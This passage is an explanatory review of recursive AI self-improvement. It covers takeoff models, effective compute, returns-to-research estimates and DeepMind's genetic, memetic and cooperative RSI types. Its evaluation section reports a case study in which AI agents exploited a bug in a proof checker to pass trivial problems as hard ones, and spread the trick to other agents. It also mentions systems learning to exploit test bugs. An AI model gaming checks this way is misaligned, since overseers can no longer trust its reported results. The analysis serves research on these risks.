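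The three estimates are not equally solid. Physicists know the sun's energy output very well, while the limits for software and chip technology are, as OscarD put it, "super speculative". On the other forum, a commenter found thirteen orders of magnitude for software implausible. The commenter expected children to spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and evolution to have heavily optimised at least the first couple of those years. Better schooling would then save little of the total. An author agreed that the figure seems like a lot but replied that the known sources of improvement over the brain easily add up to more than eight orders, and that the estimate concerns ultimate limits. The author also asked whether learning from the age of five or six could still become far more efficient. The commenter's argument applies to the schooling part of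 the estimate, not to possible improvements to the brain's algorithms.

Another commenter doubted that a fixed number of orders of magnitude can describe software progress, because some improvements change how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. For example, the computation required for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. Other things being equal, a method whose computation grew only in proportion to the length would reduce the computation by a factor of a thousand for a text of a thousand tokens and by a factor of a million for a text of a million. The room for improvement then depends on which problems people want to solve.

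Davidson and colleagues also suggest that effective compute might eventually double in about a day, roughly a hundred times as fast as now. Part of their evidence is that a population of fruit flies, each with a small brain, can double in days. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that this supports a lower bound on the top speed, not an upper one. OscarD had contrasted the hundredfold figure with the millionfold speed-up in Kokotajlo's scenario. Kokotajlo answered that he was measuring something else, which was how much faster research goes with AI than it would at the same moment if people did all of it.

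### Who would hold power

How widely each explosion would spread power depends on who owns the things it needs. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, so whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can move faster and get further. Most of the world's AI computing power and most leading developers are in the US, and Davidson and colleagues think one country or even one company could end up far ahead. An AI-technology explosion would give some influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which host much of the semiconductor industry. A full-stack explosion also needs mining, construction and energy, so Davidson and colleagues expect it to involve many more countries, including China and the Gulf states, and to spread power most widely.

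Chip production today only partly fits this picture. It spans many countries, and no country could take over all of it without a large loss of output, but a few companies control key steps. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. TSMC makes most of those chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. An older essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, argued that this kind of centralisation would allow governments to delay progress in computing by regulating chip factories.

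A supply chain with so few firms at each step spreads the power to stop an explosion more than the power to direct it. ASML could refuse to ship its machines, but it has no frontier model and no say in what its customers' customers train. TSMC sells the chips it makes, so the buyers get the computing power. The host countries don't act independently of one another either. Under pressure from the US, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. Mines and power stations have many more owners than lithography does, so the claim that power would be widely distributed is more convincing for a full-stack explosion than for an AI-technology one.

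Even a full-stack explosion could end in concentration. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If two separate blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and both grow this way, the smaller will have grown only 2.5-fold by the time the larger has grown tenfold, and the larger bloc's share will be 86 per cent. The leader needs more than half of world output at the start, since otherwise the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The US has about a quarter, but the US and its allies already have more than half. Cutting off trade would lower output, because every bloc would have to rebuild missing parts of the chip industry, but a bloc that expected to dominate afterwards might accept a brief loss.

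Forethought takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy the leader. An American AI company would earn the most by selling its AI's advice to factories worldwide. German workers would then build the new robots in German factories, and later generations of robots would start out there too. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would nearly stop once AIs had replaced the people who know the secrets. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

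The order of the explosions therefore matters. If software does not take off by itself, many countries may have similar AI when the industrial expansion starts, and the owners of factories and energy can bargain. If a software explosion comes first, its winner starts the industrial expansion with a large lead and may be able to design replacements for suppliers it once depended on. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the country that leads in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage. That country need not be the one that developed the best AI. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race for industrial dominance.

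### What the division hides

In Forethought's scheme, the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits to its scaffolding, the tasks that SPADE generates and the training code that Claude writes for Anthropic all count as software. Grouping them is reasonable for estimating how long a cycle takes, but an overseer would have to watch these channels in different ways, since reviewers can read scaffolding and training code but not weights.

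Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary" and list ways to divide them further. They could separate post-training and scaffolding from pre-training, or data generation from learning algorithms. Data and algorithms have similar delays, though data from physical experiments would take longest. They keep all of these in one software loop because they expect AI to automate the fast parts first and then shorten the slow ones, and because they think the slow parts contribute little to progress.

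That last judgement is doubtful for data. SPADE, for example, needed human-written documents to keep its tasks varied. Robots and laboratory science need measurements of the physical world, which are expensive to collect. Forethought also includes gains from better data in its physical limits, but doesn't estimate what obtaining that data would take. A software loop could therefore stall for lack of good data while its algorithms could still improve a lot.

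The division between the chip loops is also hard to apply to costs. A process improvement that lets a factory print twice as many chips counts as chip technology, although it increases quantity. A commenter on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* noted that the limit for chip technology concerns energy, while the price of chips currently constrains developers more than the price of electricity. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore add a few more orders of magnitude, which might belong to either loop. An author agreed and defended only the combined total for the two loops. The commenter also expected a full-stack explosion to look more like growth of the whole economy than like automated chip factories, since at least the energy supply has to grow too. An author accepted this as well.

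Investment has no loop of its own. Davidson and colleagues hold the reinvested share of output constant when they explain acceleration. In their example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, of which 2 are reinvested, so inputs grow by 1 per cent. If the owners reinvested 4 units instead, inputs would grow by 2 per cent without any improvement in the technology. An observer who saw only the faster growth could easily conclude that the loop had become stronger.

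Spending on AI chips has grown quickly. A developer that doubles its order may get chips that a rival would otherwise have bought, or chips from a new factory that people designed and built. Neither case is an example of the chip production loop, in which AI and robots do the building. If the money came from selling AI, there is a feedback loop, but it runs through customers and lenders, and Davidson and colleagues do not analyse it separately. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know how long a factory takes to build, how much human labour goes into each chip, and whether AI is reducing either, because a count of chips does not show this.

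## How takeoff models turn channels into equations

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how quickly AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The modeler chooses which channels get their own variable, and those choices partly determine the forecast. For example, if a model has no variable for chip research, chip research can't speed anything up in it, however good the AI becomes.

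Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2023, is an early takeoff model. It has one research sector for software, another for chips, and a variable for spending on computing. As Davidson and Houlden point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), it also covers partial automation, where AI does some research tasks and people do the rest.

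GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, is closer to economists' growth models. In the model, a planner who looks ahead divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released its AI Futures model in late 2025. The model covers software research in detail, including coding, running experiments and "research taste" (the judgement about which experiments are worth running). It takes its chip supply from an outside forecast.

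Economists built the other two models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI development as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce.

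| Model | Software | Hardware | Investment | Data | Human research labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Own research sector | Own research sector | Yes, spending on computing | No variable | Yes, in both research sectors |
| GATE | Improves with research spending | Improves with research spending | Yes, the planner chooses it | No variable | Not separate; output buys research |
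| AI Futures model | Yes, the main loop | Quantity of computing, from an outside forecast | Not separate; part of that forecast | No variable | Yes, including research taste |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | A research sector | A research sector | Yes, output pays for research | Could be added as a sector | Yes, on tasks AI has not taken over |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Quantity of computing, in three uses | Yes, output pays for computing and data | Yes | Yes |

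Data has its own variable in only one of the five models, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on it. Scaffolding has no column because any model that includes it counts it as software.

Some well-known disagreements about takeoff follow from these choices. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* sorts forecasters into two camps. One expects steady progress followed by an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, driven by algorithms (for example, *AI 2027*). The other expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots (for example, GATE). In GATE, money buys research, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. In the AI Futures model, AI improves software directly, while the chip supply changes independently.

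### Effective compute

The models have a common currency, effective compute, which multiplies the channels together:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times T, \qquad T = \text{spending} \times \text{computing per dollar}$$

$T$ is training compute, and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can train an equally good model this year with a third of last year's compute, $A$ has tripled. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on pre-training loss fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

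Because the channels are multiplied together, one can substitute for another, so doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling the chips. Progress can also continue when one channel stops growing. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year if spending stayed flat.

### How the returns parameter sets the pace

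Effective compute describes the level of progress. To get a feedback loop, a model also needs a link from research effort back to $A$, and the returns parameter $r$ supplies it. Let $Q$ be all the research effort spent on a technology so far, in units that make

$$A = Q^{\,r}$$

To double $A$, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before. If a fixed number of people do the research, each doubling also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as long, so progress slows for any $r$.

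Now suppose that AI does all the research and that effort per month is proportional to $A$, because twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. During each doubling, effort then arrives twice as fast as during the last one:

$$\frac{\text{length of the next doubling}}{\text{length of this doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

| $r$ | Ratio | Lengths of the first four doublings, in months |
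|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

At $r = 2$, the infinite series of doublings takes a total of 41 months. Bostrom's formula gives the same kind of finite-time explosion when recalcitrance falls.

Applied to the chip history that Thorstad cited, the formula gives an $r$ of nearly 5. According to 80,000 Hours, investment rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, which is about 4 doublings of effort for about 20 doublings of output. The estimate is rough because the 18-fold figure is for yearly rather than cumulative effort. Progress would have accelerated sharply if effort had grown as fast as chip power, but the effort came from people and grew much more slowly.

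### Two weak loops that add up

Suppose software and chip technology each have $r = 0.6$. If AI automates only software research and chips stay the same, each doubling takes 1.59 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. The same happens if AI automates only chip research.

If AI does both, better software and better chips each increase the number of AI researchers, so total effort depends on the product of the two efficiencies. With a fixed share of this effort going to each field, both cumulative totals grow in proportion to the same $Q$:

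$$A_{\text{software}} \times A_{\text{chips}} \;\propto\; Q^{0.6} \times Q^{0.6} = Q^{1.2}$$

The two channels' parameters add to 1.2, so each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and growth accelerates. An analyst who tested the channels separately would have found both parameters below 1 and forecast a slowdown. Forethought can add the parameters of its three loops by the same arithmetic.

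This illustrative example assumes that AI does all the research in both fields, that $r$ never changes, that experiments always have enough computing power, and that neither field is near a physical limit. It also assumes no delays, so a better chip design would instantly improve every chip in use. In practice, only the software loop's own 0.6 applies until the new chips arrive.

Delay affects both how fast a loop runs and how soon anyone would notice it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the length of a development cycle and the strength of the feedback among the things to measure. Its "recursive reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Like Yudkowsky's $k$, it has a threshold of 1. A system can cross this threshold before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress doesn't necessarily mean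 that a system has crossed it.

With more fields, or fields that help each other unequally, simple addition stops working. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derived a general condition that uses a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in the row's field speeds up when technology in the column's field gets 1 per cent better. For the example above,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.33 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

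The 1s are there because a 1 per cent improvement in one field gives the other 1 per cent more researchers. The 0.33s are lower because a field's own improvement also uses up its easy ideas, which subtracts 0.67 when $r = 0.6$. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, in effect the strength of feedback across the whole network, is above 1. Here it is 1.33, and without the links between the fields it would be 0.33.

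Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, produced a singularity within six years. If software is already close to its threshold, a small contribution from other fields can bring the total above it. They also found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but much of what sceptics dispute is whether it will.

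### Estimates of r for AI software

Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed the evidence on software in a 2025 Forethought report. They drew heavily on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who had compared how fast several kinds of software improved with how fast the research behind them grew. The central estimate of this ratio was about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback from automated research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns and accelerate progress without new chips.

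Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were very wide and extended below 1. Ho and Whitfill also had little confidence in the data, because the available measures of research input and output are poor. For instance, a company's headcount doesn't show how many of its staff do research.

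A deeper problem with estimating $r$ from past data is that staff and computing grew together. Crediting all the progress to researchers therefore overstates what additional researchers could do with the same computers.

Even if we knew $r$ with confidence, we would know only whether doublings get shorter. Davidson and Houlden therefore also model the size of the first speed-up after automation and the distance to the limits of software. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson's central guess in March 2025 was three years of progress in one year, and he thought ten was possible. Efficiency has been growing more than threefold a year, so three years of progress in one would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million within a year on the same hardware.

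### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the supply of chips for experiments doesn't, most of the researchers may end up waiting for chips.

Economists usually describe this with a production function of the form

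$$R = \big(aL^{\rho} + (1-a)E^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $R$ is effective research effort, $L$ is research labour (human or AI), $E$ is computing for experiments and $a$ is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. When it is above 1, more labour can raise research effort without limit even if computing stays fixed. When it is below 1 there is a ceiling.

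The height of the ceiling depends heavily on $\sigma$. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, unlimited labour would only double research effort if $\sigma$ were 0.5, but would raise it 32-fold if $\sigma$ were 0.83. So a value below 1 rules out an endless software explosion but could still allow a large one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing had become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company that can easily substitute computing for researchers should respond by buying much more computing per researcher. The companies seemed to have done so when Whitfill and Wu measured total research computing, which gave an estimate of about 2.6. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead measured how many experiments each company could run at close to the size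 of the leading models. Those models had grown so fast that the extra computing bought few additional experiments of that size. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The disagreement is over whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. If a researcher can learn from a small model what will work in a large one, automated researchers can run many small tests, choose them more carefully and stop the bad ones early. Eth and Davidson pointed to such workarounds. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality, so the same chips can run more experiments.

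But some improvements show their value only at scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pre-training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models and only 1.5-fold at small scale. A laboratory restricted to small experiments might have missed much of that difference. Also, no company has come near having a thousand times as many researchers per chip, so we can't tell from the record what would happen at that ratio.

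To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing. This would be expensive, but using AI labour in place of people would make it cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing and with both.

### How strong the loop is now

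The worked examples assumed that research effort doubles whenever algorithmic efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that companies could measure. They also avoid the term RSI and look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computing. In the notation used here, their condition is

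$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The elasticity $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage change in research effort $R$ for a 1 per cent change in AI capability $C$. Similarly, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage change in capability for a 1 per cent change in algorithmic efficiency $A$. Capability is defined as $C = e^{\text{ECI}}$, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. This makes $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ roughly the proportional gain in research effort from one extra ECI point.

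They set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They set $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With these values, progress accelerates by itself only if each ECI point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent.

The actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, well short of 15. This means a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a bit under 50 per cent, compared with the 100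 per cent assumed in the worked examples.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people's impressions of their own work. Labour is also only one input to research. Both problems make the 9 per cent an overestimate, which strengthens the conclusion, but other parts of the calculation could reverse it.

The gain per point is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would have been 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold.

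The value of $r$ matters just as much. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training alone. Epoch's Anson Ho has since estimated progress across the whole training process, including post-training, at tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, which the present loop would exceed. But effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would mean a lower $r$ and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months.

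In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is best read as weak evidence that the software loop was below its threshold on average from early 2025 to mid-2026.

The simpler version of the model also leaves out economic feedback. In the fuller version, better AI raises output, which pays for more computing and data, and these economic loops add to the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues didn't calibrate the fuller version, partly because the economic loops are slower. On their numbers, the software loop contributes a little under 0.6 towards the total of 1 needed for acceleration. Extra training computing alone would supply the rest if each ECI point raised the training computing budget by about 7 per cent.

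It is hard to say how much AI companies' spending responds to each gain in capability. Their revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund most of the spending because they expect future returns. Gains in capability seem to have had little effect on the wider economy so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

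### What effective compute hides

Modellers don't observe $A$ directly. They usually calculate it as the rise in capability that growth in computing doesn't explain, so a cleaner dataset counts towards it just as a better training algorithm does. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, part of past growth in $A$ came from buying examples and tasks that people wrote, and an AI that only writes better training code would not speed that part up. Cunningham and colleagues add that filtering pre-training text seems to give a one-time boost, while AI could help supply post-training tasks, as SPADE does, for much longer.

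$A$ also combines parts that AI can improve with parts that it can't. Suppose training has two steps that each use one unit of computing, and AI reduces the computing needed only for the second. A tenfold improvement in that step cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 1.01, a further gain of only 9 per cent. The first improvement would look like the start of an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect spurts because AI is likely to help most with parts whose results are easy to check. Some of those parts also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

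The multiplication sign itself may be wrong. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many algorithmic improvements pay off only with enough computing behind them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 adds nothing more, whereas the usual formula, $A \times T$, would give 100,000. A software explosion on fixed chips would stop there, and doubling the chips would then quadruple capability. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same findings, which is that developers expected ever more computing and so had no reason to look for algorithms that they would never have enough chips to use well. In that case, the bias towards large scale reflects what researchers were looking for and is weaker evidence of what automated researchers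 could find if chips were scarce.

Finally, effective compute is an input, and its relation to what AI can do is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues note that steady exponential growth in effective compute could bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between. The relation may also differ between kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising training code while improving much more slowly at the work most businesses would pay for, perhaps for lack of suitable data. A chart of effective compute would show the acceleration but not which abilities had improved.

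## Google DeepMind's three types: designs, data and cooperation

A Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, published in June 2026 and since revised, examines how AI might go from roughly median human ability to outperforming large organisations of experts. It divides recursive self-improvement (RSI) into three types by analogy with the processes that made humans more capable. In genetic RSI, AI improves the designs from which agents are built. In memetic RSI, it accumulates reusable products of thought, such as proofs, tools, notes and training data. In cooperative RSI, a group of agents saves resources by specialising and reinvests what it saves. This scheme separates better training algorithms from cleaner datasets, whereas effective compute combines them in one variable.

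### Designs as genes

The counterpart of DNA is whatever specifies how to build an agent, including its architecture, training code, scaffolding and chip blueprints. An AI improves one of these, developers build a new agent from the result, and the new agent may be better at finding the next improvement. Human genes change slowly because mutations are random and each takes a generation to test. An AI could instead find the part of its "DNA" that limits it and rewrite that part.

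Current examples include machine-learned chip layout, AlphaEvolve and neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network structures, trains and tests them, and keeps the ones that score best. Genewein and colleagues count these as weak loops because people still run much of the cycle. They also doubt that genetic RSI could go as fast as the comparison suggests, since even a fast AI researcher has to wait for its experiments, which may keep getting larger, and for factories to make any chips it designs.

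### AlphaZero and improvement through data

Over the last 50,000 years, culture has increased people's abilities more than genetic change has. Someone who learns calculus from a textbook, for example, doesn't have to invent it. AI systems could accumulate culture much faster than people because they can write, copy and read cultural products such as textbooks far more quickly.

AlphaZero shows how this can become a loop while the design stays fixed. DeepMind introduced the program in 2017 as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, and it learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. For any position, its neural network gives each move $a$ a probability $p(a)$ and estimates the result of the game, $v$. A search then explores hundreds of continuations, mostly those that the network favours, and produces revised probabilities $\pi(a)$ based on how often it visited each move. AlphaZero plays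 both sides this way until the game ends with a result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training then reduces

$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)$$

The squared term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result, and the sum pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 5 per cent and the search raises this to 60 per cent. After training, the network favours the move before any search, so the next search can look further ahead and produce better data.

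This works only if the search plays better than the network. In DeepMind's 2017 results for AlphaGo Zero, the finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. That gap multiplies the expected odds against a fixed opponent about 200,000-fold, so the network still had a far stronger player to learn from.

Genewein and colleagues see a similar opportunity in training language models on answers that earlier models reached through long reasoning. A company with billions of users might collect a great deal of material just beyond its current model's ability. This could help with what they call the data wall, the point at which developers run out of suitable new data. Some estimates place that point within this decade.

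They also name AlphaZero as a loop that levelled off, even though its conditions were unusually good, since the rules of chess determine the result of every game exactly and with negligible computation. Without an outside check or new data, training on a model's own output can make later models worse. Suppose a model estimates the mean and variance of some quantity from 100 examples, then generates 100 new ones as the only data for its successor. If it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by 100 instead of 99, each generation loses 1 per cent of the variance on average, and after 100 generations about 63 per cent is gone. Developers can avoid much of this loss by keeping the original data in the training set, and SPADE's need for human documents is consistent with this.

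Shared experience is also less useful than the speed of copying suggests, because logs can omit the information behind a decision. If an engineer chose a repair after reading a private message, a log without that message shows only a confident choice. A model trained on such logs may learn to choose confidently without the information, and may even treat its own choice as evidence that the repair was right.

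DeepMind's researchers also describe an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones. They think it highly improbable that a current model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. AlphaZero found good moves that no person had taught it, but this is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because people had supplied the rules of the games.

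### Whether designs and data stay distinct

Training code, like a proof or a note, is a product of thought stored in files. Designs differ from proofs and notes in their purpose; Genewein and colleagues describe them as the instructions and blueprints for producing agents. Unlike a bad note, which an agent can ignore, a bad line in the training code affects every model trained with it.

The distinction therefore depends on how an output is used. AlphaEvolve wrote a kernel for training Gemini and a formula for assigning jobs in data centres. The kernel counts as a design because it is part of how developers make a model, while the formula is closer to an ordinary tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify because its scaffolding counts as design, but one of its edits added a tool for viewing part of a file, and tools are a standard example of memetic improvement.

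Training data is harder to classify, because it also helps determine what agent is produced. If the instructions for producing an agent include everything that shapes the result, the data belongs with the designs and memetic RSI loses its main example. The weights are no easier to classify, because they result from training on data, but copying them is the normal way to start another agent. Genewein and colleagues compare source code to DNA and an agent's memory to its lifetime experience, which seems to group the weights with experience.

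Human biology has a barrier between the memetic and genetic types that AI lacks. Learning chemistry doesn't change the genes a person passes on, but a coding agent that discovers a trick at work can write it into its own scaffolding the same day, which moves the trick from the memetic type to the genetic type with its wording unchanged.

Developers can still separate the two in an experiment, by changing the code and the data one at a time. These scores are invented:

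| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old training code | 50 | 55 |
| New training code | 53 | 63 |

The new code adds 3 points by itself and the new data adds 5, but together they add 13. The remaining 5 points come from the combination, perhaps because the new code can learn from examples that the old code could not use. There is no correct way to assign those points to one type. This problem doesn't arise in AlphaZero, because nobody changed the design during the run. In a company that changes both every week, the share of progress credited to data depends partly on which change the analyst counts first.

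So the two types describe different roles the same file can play. The distinction is still useful to an overseer, who would want stricter review for a change that every later model inherits than for a note that one agent might read.

### A larger group or a better one

Cooperative RSI starts from the division of labour. When people specialise, each becomes more productive, so the group needs fewer resources for the same work and can use what it saves to support more members and finer specialisation. Agents could do the same with computing power.

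Cooperation between agents counts as recursive improvement only if its gains make further gains possible. This is close to Yampolskiy's requirement that a system get better at getting better, applied to a group. Adding agents does not by itself meet this condition. If a company doubles its chips, runs 2,000 copies of a model instead of 1,000 and gets twice the work done, the group is larger but no better. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as a separate route to superintelligence that needs no recursion. They cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, and such a group might outperform any human organisation through size and coordination alone.

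A simple model shows that such a loop can be real and still small. Suppose the computing budget is fixed, and the cost of running each agent falls in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$ as the group grows to $n$ agents, because larger groups can specialise more. Someone then finds a better way to divide the work, which pays for 10 per cent more agents. Those agents allow finer specialisation, which pays for a few more, and so on. For $\beta$ below 1, the group settles at

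$$1.1^{\,1/(1-\beta)}$$

times its original size. At $\beta = 0.2$ the total gain is 12.7 per cent instead of 10, and at 0.5 it is 21 per cent. Only as $\beta$ reaches 1 does the process stop settling. The model also leaves out the work of coordination, which would lower these figures. Genewein and colleagues expect larger groups to need more orchestration and bureaucracy, and nobody knows how quickly that burden grows for AI.

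They also say that specialisation among agents today is often superficial. A developer may call one agent the programmer and another the tester when both are the same model with different prompts. People gain from specialising partly because it takes years to become a chemist or a lawyer, and nobody has time to learn every profession. A general model can switch roles in seconds, so it gains much less from keeping to one. Dividing the work may still help, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, but this benefit doesn't require the agents to differ.

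One reason to keep the agents identical is that copies can pool what they learn directly, by averaging the updates that training would make to their weights. Specialists with different weights generally can't do this. The nearest current example of deeper specialisation is within individual mixture-of-experts models, where a routing component sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Genewein and colleagues consider this specialisation fairly rigid. They have little evidence on groups of specialised agents at the frontier, because developers mostly train generalists.

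If agents come to specialise more deeply, each might build up its own notes, tools and training examples. Most of what accumulates would then be memetic. Cooperative RSI would remain a separate type only if the way the agents divide the work also improved. A researcher could check this by running the same agents, with the same notes and equal budgets, under the old and the new organisation.

### The evaluation problem

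All three types need a way to tell whether a change helped. Genewein and colleagues count the difficulty of measuring this among the most plausible obstacles to recursive improvement, along with the cost of experiments and the tendency of training loops to level off. Strong optimisation quickly saturates fixed benchmarks. Progress may then stall because the benchmarks no longer show which changes help, or the system may learn to exploit bugs in the test.

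The difficulty of evaluating a design depends on what the evaluator measures. Timing a kernel takes little compute and is fairly reliable, but testing an architecture means training a model and running benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 98 per cent on 500 questions. A new design that removes a quarter of the remaining errors would raise the score to 98.5 per cent, but the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the developer can't tell whether the higher score is due to the design or to chance.

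Data has the opposite problem, because filtering works worst where the model is weakest. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct solution and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If the model solves a tenth of its tasks, 69 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct. If the tasks get harder and it solves one in a hundred, only 17 per cent are correct. The checker's error rates have not changed, but most of the new training data is now wrong. AlphaZero did not have this problem in chess because the rules determine the result of each game without error.

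An exploit can also spread through a group of agents. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment from *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), which Genewein co-wrote. Its agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The paper suggests that these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose penalties or call in the experimenters. That is an optimistic reading of a single case study, and agents with these powers would themselves have to resist persuasion and collusion.

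The episode also shows how the types combine. The trick was a reusable idea, the group spread it, and a later model could have learned it by training on the "proofs".

DeepMind's researchers suggest two ways to keep AI systems from exhausting the tests used to evaluate them. Developers could automate test creation, for example through competitive games or by having one AI set problems for another. Competition stays difficult as the players improve, but it mainly ranks them against one another, and an AI that sets the problems becomes part of the loop it is supposed to check. Alternatively, developers could judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. These are harder to exhaust, but the feedback is sparse and slow, which limits how fast the loop can run.

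### Compared with software and hardware

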